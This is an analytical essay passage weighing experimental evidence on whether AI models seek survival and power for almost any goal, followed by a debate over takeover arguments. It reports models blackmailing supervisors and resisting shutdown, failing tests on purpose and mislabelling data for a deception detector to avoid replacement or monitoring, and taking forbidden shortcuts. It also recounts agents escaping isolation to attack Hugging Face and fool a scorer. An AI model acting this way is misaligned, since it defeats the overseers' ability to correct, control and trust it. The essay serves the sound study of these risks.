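Experiments on existing models can provide some evidence about whether AIs seek survival and resources because these help with almost any goal. If so, changing an AI's goal but not its situation should have little effect on how often it resists shutdown. The AI should also stop resisting when staying on no longer helps it achieve its goal.

An ideal experiment would give one model many unrelated jobs, such as translating letters, keeping accounts and designing gardens. The experimenters would threaten to switch it off during each job and compare how often it resisted. None of the studies below does quite this. Most keep the job the same and change the threat, the instructions or the usefulness of misbehaving. These studies are therefore better at showing whether models misbehave because it is useful than whether models would misbehave when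 given almost any goal.

### A threat of replacement

The best-known experiment comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of what the company called agentic misalignment. As Thorstad recounts it, Claude 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic also tried to separate two possible causes of harmful actions: a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, and a threat to replace the model. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that either could be enough. Models leaked confidential documents when their goal conflicted with the company's new direction, and the threat of replacement alone also led to harmful actions.

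The leaks fit the takeover argument fairly well, since a model that has been given a goal has a reason to obstruct people who abandon that goal. The effect of the threat of replacement alone is harder to explain. If a successor will do the same job at least as well, replacing the model doesn't harm the job. Bostrom's version of self-preservation allows for this, because the agent cares that something continues to pursue its goal. A model that misbehaves when threatened only with replacement may doubt that its successor will do the job as well, value its own survival, or be continuing a familiar kind of story.

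The model could plausibly have been role-playing, because the emails gave it both a motive for blackmail and the information to carry it out. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the samples where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. So it probably wasn't just giving the testers what it thought they wanted. But a model can take a situation to be real and still do what a character in a thriller would do. The experimenters also didn't choose which samples the model would call real, so whatever led it to say so might also have made blackmail more likely.

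AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports two general criticisms of such work. The first is that researchers find the behaviour by searching for it, so nobody knows how common it is in ordinary use. The second is that the AI may have misunderstood its instructions or received conflicting ones, for example when it deletes important material.

### Unfinished tasks

Conflicting instructions matter a great deal in the shutdown study by Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, first published in 2025. In the set-up Thorstad describes, thirteen models had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a message that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88%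 and 95% of the time.

Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the experimenters made clear that it should allow shutdown even if that interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% when they said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Even if the models were only trying to finish their task, their behavior is consistent with the instrumental convergence thesis. A model with the goal of finishing a set of problems has a reason to stay on until it has finished, just as Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stay on to play chess. A better objection is that the models may have carried on because they were trying to follow instructions, since the experimenters had told them to solve the problems and, in the basic version, hadn't told them to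 put shutdown first. If a model's goal is to follow its instructions, then changing the instructions changes what the goal requires, and this change largely determined whether GPT-5 and o3 carried on.

In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told three leading models how to let themselves be shut down, by continuing to request problems, and the models stopped resisting shutdown. They also stopped resisting when told that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model that cared about surviving should have resisted more after learning this. However, Zhang and colleagues report that in Schlatter's experiments, telling models they would never run again modestly increased sabotage among those that already resisted.

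Thorstad adds that nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept running, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. The results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems fair for those models under clear instructions, but it is less reassuring about situations that nobody foresaw when writing the instructions.

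### When the shortcut is useless

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether models still misbehave when they have nothing to gain. It gave ten models seven office-style computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules normally forbade. In one task, a cloud service is about to run short of funds, and the agent can either cut costs and ask for an extension or take credits from another team. In another, the agent must submit its analyses before its machine shuts down, and it can interfere with the shutdown controls to gain time.

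Each task came in eight versions, and every model did each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Five of the versions show what made the difference:

| Shortcut | Official route | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | Open | 4 |
| Forbidden but useful, and success is critical | Open | 4 |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | 37 |
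| Permitted and useful | Open | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | Open | 1 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they differ only in whether the shortcut helped with the task. Models took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, so they weren't taking it just because it was available. Telling them that success was critical had no effect.

This is good evidence that models choose means that suit their task, but weaker evidence of any wider plan. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that in 83 of the 86 cases, the records supported a shortcut taken for the sake of the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first. They found no sign of coherent planning against the users. A trained habit of getting tasks done would explain most of this, and a small follow-up with two Gemini models suggests that the habit is fairly easy to redirect. With the official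 route blocked, those models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they also had an approved way to report that they were stuck.

The study provides little evidence about how the goal itself matters, because its seven tasks differ in their shortcuts as well as their goals. Three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, perhaps because their goals encouraged misbehaviour or because their shortcuts were easier to take. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that showing a shortcut was useful for a task doesn't establish convergence across final goals.

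The choice of model mattered. The two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each. In the cloud task with the official route blocked, GPT-5.5 reported how much money was missing and left the task unfinished. The models that took the credits had the same assignment, so something else must have made the difference, such as a stronger tendency in GPT-5.5 to follow rules.

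### Whose fate is at stake?

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models and came closer to varying what an agent has a reason to protect. In each of their 142 scenarios, a simulated person lets the agent make a decision about itself, such as whether to hand its work to a replacement. They ran 6,944 episodes with 15 models and found self-preservation in 26.4% of them. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

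"Self-preservation" here covers anything an agent does, for whatever reason, to block, delay or undo a decision to shut it down, replace it, limit it or retrain it. This broad category includes protesting and then complying. It also includes handing the decision back to the person, which Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 43% of its cases and which may sometimes be sensible. Still, in 70% of all cases, the outcome the person needed never happened.

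Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios in which the agent faces the same decision but something different is at stake:

| The agent's decision | Only the agent is affected | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to answer a knowledge test honestly | 24% fail on purpose when a high score means replacement and deletion | 5% when the score has no such consequence |
| How to label examples for a deception detector | 21% mislabel deceptive ones when the detector will monitor the agent | 7% when it will monitor a peer or a human employee |
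| Whether to uninstall itself and delete its memory | 10% resist | 54% when the memory also holds a free clinic's only copy of its notes |
| Whether to carry out a cost cut | 51% resist when the cut removes the agent | 64% when it removes an ordinary tool |

In the test and labelling scenarios, the agents behaved worse when their own future was at stake. In the clinic scenario, most agents would delete themselves when nobody else lost anything, but more than half resisted when patients might suffer, which suggests a motive other than self-preservation. An agent that defends an ordinary tool isn't preserving itself either, and may think the cut is a mistake.

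The agents' stated reasons were just as varied. They cited their own fate in 37% of the self-preservation cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. These reasons seem to have some connection with how the agents behaved. When Zhang and colleagues changed the threat from permanent deletion to a restricted mode, cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% of episodes to 3%, while cases in which they cited the task stayed at 12%.

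Agents with different concerns all tried to stay on, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, but how often they tried depended heavily on the concern. Adding the clinic's notes made resistance five times as common, and one model showed self-preservation sixteen times as often as another. These differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that the goal hardly matters, at least for today's models.

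In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) attributes the behaviour in this kind of experiment to instrumental convergence rather than a survival instinct: it results from pursuing a goal with tools and an awareness of one's situation. This explanation fits the clinic and the maths problems well, but it fits less well with another result that Zhang and colleagues describe. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini and colleagues tested whether a model's verdict on an upgrade depended on whether it was the system to be replaced. Models favoured themselves most when the successor was only slightly better. An agent that cared only about the job would normally welcome even a slight improvement, unless switching had drawbacks, so the bias probably doesn't come from pursuing the job. The models might have picked it up from human writing, in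 which people seldom volunteer to be replaced.

Several motives can produce the same action, as Gerson and Aditya emphasise in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that a worrying action can come from mere confusion, so the action alone doesn't establish that a model is misaligned. Pairs of scenarios help identify the motive because they change one possible motive at a time. They can't exclude role-play, although Zhang and colleagues found that telling agents they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%.

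### Making a model more goal-directed

Defenders of the takeover argument can reply that low rates in today's models prove little, because the argument is about AIs that capably pursue final goals. An assistant that usually does what it is told and then stops may not be such an AI. Elstner's summary of a 2026 study with Mia Hopman and other colleagues gives this reply some support. It reports that agents in four realistic settings almost never schemed, with the one exception of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had a scheming rate of 3% in one setting. Prompts the researchers designed to encourage agency and goal-directedness could raise the rate sharply, but prompts taken from real products rarely did.

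These prompts encouraged the models to pursue goals rather than leaving them to discover that power would be useful. The difference matters even more in *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026). Adding a long-term goal greatly increased scheming in that study, but the added goals were themselves aims such as self-preservation and influence.

Training might also make a model more goal-directed. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues asked in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark has 76 tasks on themes such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used it to follow a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through 16 stages of training. Another AI judged whether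 each answer showed the relevant kind of reasoning:

| Stage of training | Share of answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 38% |
| Early in reinforcement learning, at its highest | 46% |
| At the end of reinforcement learning | 12% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as maths and coding. If optimising a model against any objective steadily made it more inclined to seek power, the rate should have kept rising. Alarming wording in some tasks didn't explain the pattern. The exact figures are less certain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak and 88% at the end.

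This result counts against a simple link between reinforcement learning and power-seeking, but not against the instrumental convergence thesis itself. The model was small, and power would not have helped it solve maths problems during training. The benchmark also scores what a model writes, not what it does when it has something to gain. Alparslan and colleagues varied the training but kept the tasks fixed, so they didn't test whether the model would reason the same way about a different final goal.

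### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents went beyond writing about instrumental goals during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI. The test involved tens of thousands of agents, many of which had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI then let outside researchers examine the agents' records, including their written reasoning. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

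The investigators used other AI agents to classify the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. Most had more than one:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the program that scored the test, or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
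| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or other attempts for about 30. The agents already had a way to cheat but believed the scorer would check how they had got their answers. METR's understanding is that OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents were acting on a mistaken belief.

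METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI that did much of the analysis, was also one of the two models known to have taken part, and METR couldn't rule out that its analysis was misleading. The general conclusion about the scorer is still fairly well supported, because the agents discussed the scorer at length in their messages and spent days on projects to fool it.

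Defenders of the takeover argument can find much support here. In the earlier comparison of six goals, an AI that wanted a high score on Friday's test had a reason to take over the grading computer but not to take control from people. The real agents attacked another company hoping to learn about the grading. Their goal was narrow and had nothing to do with power, yet it led them to seek credentials, wider access and allies. The impossible tasks probably made this worse. An agent can stop once it finishes its task, but one that can't finish may keep seeking access in case it helps, much as if its goal were open-ended. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot".

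Many of the agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but these rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

But critics can answer that the agents' particular goal explains their behaviour better than a general tendency to seek power does. The agents turned to Hugging Face when they thought it might help them with the scorer. One of their main coordinators also hoped it would give them control over the programs they were supposed to attack in the test. That coordinator seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, though its record ends soon afterwards. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to avoid detection by people. That doesn't look much like an attempt to escape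 human control, although METR wasn't asked to investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Self-preservation doesn't explain everything the agents did, either. Some ended their own runs, or risked failing their own tasks, to get information for the others. Bostrom's point that a goal can outlive any one copy of a program could explain some of this, but the agents had many different tasks, and helping another agent with its task doesn't complete one's own. METR mentions a simpler possible explanation, which it didn't investigate: the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in some situations.

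The incident involved hundreds of agents, but they all had one kind of goal. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of a single research model, nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they were all taking the same test. The incident therefore can't show what agents with many different goals would do.

Developers can address a narrow motive with specific fixes, such as removing impossible tasks or giving agents a way to report that they are stuck, as in the follow-up with the Gemini models. Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that people worked out this motive only after the attack, and that the next group of agents may have a different one. Someone could have correctly predicted that the agents would look for more access without knowing anything about the scorer, but would have needed to know what the agents wanted to predict where they would look and what might have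 made them stop.

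## The charge that leaving the goal out hides the premises

Some critics also object that leaving out the goal hides assumptions about how the AI's mind works. Others say that no observation could refute a story that omits the goal, or that the omission makes the claim that power is useful look like the much stronger claim that takeover is the default outcome. These objections need separate answers, since a story can hide its assumptions and still be testable.

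### Assumptions about the AI's mind

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects that the usual argument for AI takeover is a vague argument about incentives that "masks many hidden assumptions", and that pessimists mistake it for proof. As he describes the argument, developers train an AI on many kinds of task, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with all of them, so the AI either develops a general tendency to seek power or works out on each task that power would help, and it then treats the real world as one more task.

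According to Amodei, one of the most important of these premises is that the AI is obsessively focused on "a single, coherent, narrow goal" and chooses its actions purely by their results. Anthropic's researchers have found models to be more complicated than that, and Amodei favours something like the persona account, in which later training mostly selects a humanlike character instead of giving the model a new goal. Training can also teach a model how to work, so it doesn't have to derive all its methods from its goal.

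In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this a strawman and quoted an answer by Yudkowsky. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, had used the same answer against Amodei. Yudkowsky says people describe an AI with one desire only because it is easier to explain. An AI that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, leads to "exactly the same results". He says the only essential premise is that the AI does not want a universe full of conscious beings who enjoy life and care about each other. He compares the chance that a hundred desires would include that one to the chance that a hundred monkeys would type Shakespeare.

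The standard definition of the paperclip maximiser partly supports this answer. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky describes an agent whose utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by how long each one lasts. The original paperclip maximiser therefore had a single goal, but the argument doesn't depend on the AI having only one.

Yudkowsky is right about the number of goals, because an AI with two desires can behave much like an AI with one. Suppose an AI's utility is p/(p + 1) + s/(s + 1,000), where p and s are the tonnes of metal it uses for paperclips and staples. If it has a million tonnes, it does best by using about 97% for staples, because a few tonnes of paperclips nearly satisfy its desire for them.

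But "exactly the same results" is too strong. In the definition, twice as many paperclips are always twice as good, but in the later statement Yudkowsky imagines desires that level off at different rates. As with the three paperclip makers earlier, this difference can determine whether an AI would gamble on a takeover, even if the number of its desires doesn't matter.

The comparison with Shakespeare is also more doubtful than the point about staples, because it is a claim about where desires come from. Yudkowsky accepts that training on human text makes humanlike values much more likely, but thinks they remain too unlikely for this to matter in practice. Amodei thinks such values are already common in models. Counting the possible desires can't settle this disagreement. A firm objection to seizing power might also be enough to make an AI safe, and would probably be much easier to learn than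 everything people value.

Yudkowsky's answer doesn't address the other half of Amodei's complaint, that the AI is assumed to choose its actions purely by their results. Mowshowitz does address it, arguing that power is useful for any goal "it does not directly contradict", and that an AI guided by virtues or rules would also conclude that it should become more powerful. He also expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over" its psychological complexity and act optimally. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how minds change as they become more capable, and readers of a takeover story need to know that the story depends on it.

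In *1a3orn's shortform*, 1a3orn doubts that prediction. 1a3orn says many pessimistic stories assume that efforts to make AIs highly capable will inevitably make them highly coherent, meaning that they have no conflicting drives and act for the same purposes at all times. 1a3orn doubts this by analogy with people, who do different things to become more capable than they do to become more coherent.

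One reader replied that coherence only means not acting in ways that get you less of everything you want. Capable AIs may well be coherent in this weaker sense, but a person who wants both money and a clear conscience is too. Another reader replied that an incoherent AI could be more dangerous than a coherent one if it was effective enough. That is possible, but then the danger doesn't come from a long-term plan that we can predict from the fact that power is useful.

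1a3orn also noticed an assumption about what counts as one AI. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 acts as a single agent that persists over time, whereas the chatbots of the day shared no memories between different users' conversations. The July 2026 break-in makes this assumption easier to accept, since hundreds of separate agents worked together, although they had different tasks.

The wider literature states these premises openly. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) begins its outline of the argument with the premise that superhuman AIs would probably be goal-directed, and gives reasons to expect this before looking for gaps. *The Problem*, MIRI's own introduction by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), lists goal-oriented behaviour and wrong goals among its main points. *The Basic Case For Doom*, a sympathetic essay, complains that Yudkowsky's parables can obscure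 a fairly simple argument, one step of which is that AIs will have long-term goals. The charge of concealment therefore applies more to the stories than to the wider literature.

### Amodei's own version

Amodei also worries about takeover, and defends what the essay calls a more moderate version of the pessimistic position. He argues that AIs already develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these will be focused and persistent and some will be destructive, at first on a small scale and later perhaps on one that threatens humanity. He writes, "We don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens".

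The essay does give examples. An AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and must defeat all the other players. It might also have a power-hungry personality, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind. In most of these cases the AI isn't seeking power as a means to something else, so Amodei's version doesn't depend on the instrumental convergence thesis, a single goal or perfect coherence.

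Amodei's argument does leave out how often such behaviours would occur. Suppose one strange behaviour in a hundred is persistent, and one in a hundred of those would threaten humanity if a powerful AI had it. If the behaviours arise independently, a thousand strange behaviours give about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic case, and ten thousand give 63%. If developers catch 99% of the catastrophic cases in time, the figures fall to about 0.1% and 1%. Nobody knows the real numbers. The argument works with any of them only because its conclusion is modest, namely that the risk is real and not trivial to deal with.

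Amodei's more modest claim is hard to call exaggerated, but it is also harder to test than the argument it replaces, because almost any misbehaviour fits it. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* classes arguments of this kind, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, as weak. It still treats the risk as serious, estimating the probability of doom at 2–20%.

In a September 2026 post, Amodei later offered a more concrete scenario of persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, strongly disagreed with the post but welcomed this scenario. It doesn't require a particular final goal either, but people can look for botnets and measure how long they last.

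### What could refute a story without a goal?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), co-founders of the company Mechanize, direct the second complaint at Yudkowsky and Soares. The three ask for a theory of training that also makes predictions about today's AIs. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for an actual unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. Millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations unlike anything in training, and rarely catch one plotting to kill everyone.

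Yudkowsky and Soares reply in advance that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its motives, because training rewarded friendly talk and an AI with any of many different goals could act friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone, and perhaps most possible reasons for sharing cookies aren't generous, but nobody should believe there is such a plot without specific evidence. The comparison is a good objection to judging motives by counting the possible ones. It is less convincing as reassurance about AI, because we have long experience of coworkers and almost none of AIs that could get away with harming us.

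In a reply to the essay, S.K. makes the related argument that no existing AI can take over or survive without people, so an AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. Another reader argues in the comments that some dangerous behaviour might not appear until AIs are very capable, and that when researchers do produce it in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial.

These replies explain why good behaviour today is weak evidence against a takeover, but not how it could be no evidence at all if bad behaviour is evidence for one. Yudkowsky and Soares list incidents such as blackmail and cheating, and write that these incidents look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. If so, a lack of such incidents has to count against the theory.

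Suppose the theory gives each new model a 60% chance of causing a worrying incident, and a more optimistic theory gives it 30%. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability of the pessimistic theory to 67% if the first model causes an incident. If the first five models cause none, they should instead lower it to about 6%. These figures are invented, but a theory's supporters need some such figures before they can say that an incident confirms it.

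Barnett and colleagues add that the incidents look human rather than alien. S.K. disagrees, citing GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which is hard to explain by a human motive. Here they disagree about which goals AIs have, so neither answer would refute a story that is supposed to work for nearly all goals.

Leaving out the goal can make a story easier to refute. "An AI with almost any goal would try to take over" rules out far more than "an AI that wanted paperclips would try to take over", so there are more ways to show that it is false. But "some AI with some goal might try" rules out hardly anything, and critics have good reason to complain if a storyteller makes the first claim and retreats to this weaker one when someone produces a counterexample.

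Several observations would count against the first claim:

- Experimenters give equally capable AIs many unrelated goals and what the AIs believe is a real chance to gain power, and only a few goals lead to an attempt.
- As AIs become more capable, they get more chances to gain power in ways that would help with their tasks, but take a smaller share of them.
- Researchers learn to identify an AI's motives from its internal workings, and find that a strong objection to seizing power guides it in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones.

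A defender could explain the second observation by saying that the AIs are waiting until they can win. But developers keep replacing AIs with newer ones that may have different goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves argue that the prospect of a rival could force an AI to act sooner than it would like. If that pressure is strong, some AIs should try to take over early and fail, so several generations without an attempt would be evidence against the story, though not conclusive.

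It is also hard to say which theory an incident supports. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how agents in the summer of 2026 cooperated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. This is some evidence for a theory that predicts these subgoals regardless of the task. But eight months before the July break-in, Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score, as one of the most plausible risks from future AI. To tell the two theories apart, we would need to know what the agents would have done if the score hadn't mattered.

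People can at least commit to a test in advance. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposed that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt basically the same as it did in June 2025. Valentine admitted to not knowing how to define this precisely, and the events of 2026 have already made the condition harder to meet. The test would also be about how soon danger arrives, not whether the AI's goal matters.

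### From "useful" to "inevitable"

In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier takes the risk of takeover seriously but thinks the book doesn't justify their certainty. Collier writes that it gives the impression that the thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence". For example, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs will have strange values because developers grow them through training instead of designing them. But Yudkowsky had already reached that conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to design AIs by hand. Collier also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares treat the step from strange values to human extinction as almost too obvious to defend.

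*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply by a member of MIRI, answers that the conclusion isn't supposed to depend on any particular design. Nobody knew how to write down the right values in 2006, and nobody knows how to train them in reliably now. This reasonably defends reaching the same conclusion twice, because both methods can fail for their own reasons. But each failure then needs its own evidence, and facts about hand-written programs can't show that training will fail.

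The reply also cites with approval Peter Wildeford's summary of the book, which moves from a weak claim to a strong one. The summary begins, "Nearly any AI will want power and control, because it is useful", and a few lines later it calls eliminating humanity "a logical side effect" of the AI's pursuit of its goals. These lines cover all three of the claims that Thorstad separates, and only the first is about usefulness. The summary does say elsewhere that the AI's preferences won't match human values. That makes the strong claim more plausible, but it means the conclusion does depend on a premise about the AI's goals.

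Collier and the reply disagree in much the same way about the AI's ability to take over. The reply defines the "it" in the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, and compares building one to facing an asteroid that we get only one chance to deflect. Collier responds that such an AI can take over by definition, but that a misaligned superintelligence might not be able to. Biologists told Collier that the bioengineering in stories like Sable's would need many slow real-world experiments. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, similarly complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone dies.

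Much of the disagreement is about the word "necessarily". Collier would accept that building such an AI carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but not that every current plan is certain to fail. The word "doom" can be just as unclear. *Varieties of Doom* recounts that its author used to put the probability of doom at 12%, while warning that the word combined several different concepts. Permanent loss of control and human extinction are different outcomes, and some goals would lead to one without the other.

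Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof, since developers should have to show that their project won't destroy the world. With so much at stake, that is a strong argument for caution, and it requires only the claim that AI might take over. It therefore gives nobody a reason to present that claim as the stronger one that AI will take over.

### When it is fair to leave something out

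Every forecast leaves things out, so critics can ask for too much detail. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objects that nobody can say exactly which operations a machine would have to carry out to build a machine smarter than us. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this proves too much, and quotes Nassim Nicholas Taleb's remark that anyone in the Stone Age who could fully predict the wheel would already know how to build one. For the same reason, it would be unfair to reject every takeover story that doesn't specify the AI's exact goal.

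A forecaster can leave out a detail if the conclusion holds for all the possibilities left open. Suppose 500 litres of water seep into a basement pit every hour and an electric pump removes it. The pit holds 3,000 litres. An engineer can say that the basement will flood if the pump stops for more than six hours, without saying why it might stop. A storm, a blown fuse and a strike at the power station all have the same result, because each stops the pump and leaves the seepage unchanged.

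The estimate has a stated limit. It wouldn't apply if a drought shut down a hydroelectric plant, because the drought could dry up the seepage as well as stop the pump. To work out how likely a flood is this year, the engineer also needs records of how often the power fails for more than six hours. Saying that the basement will flood after "any failure serious enough to flood it" would be useless, because that is true of every basement.

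A takeover story can meet the same standard. "Any goal that a takeover would serve best" describes the possibilities by their result, like the failure serious enough to flood the basement. "Any goal that more resources always serve better, in an AI that doesn't mind controlling people and is very likely to win" describes them independently, so readers can check whether a takeover follows and ask how often training produces such an AI. At a minimum, a story that doesn't name the goal should disclose:

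- which kinds of goal it covers, including whether they are open-ended and how much weight they give to people
- whether the AI pursues them consistently, and whether any rule or competing motive could hold it back
- what the AI could expect if it kept cooperating, and how good its chances of taking over are
- why training would produce such an AI, and roughly how often
- whether the claim is that a takeover could happen, probably will or almost certainly will, and whether people survive it
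- what its author would have expected to see by now if the story were wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares give some of this information in their online supplement, but someone who reads only Sable's story could easily miss it. The *AI 2027* supplement goes further by giving estimates for six kinds of goal, though it doesn't give the probability of a takeover under each.
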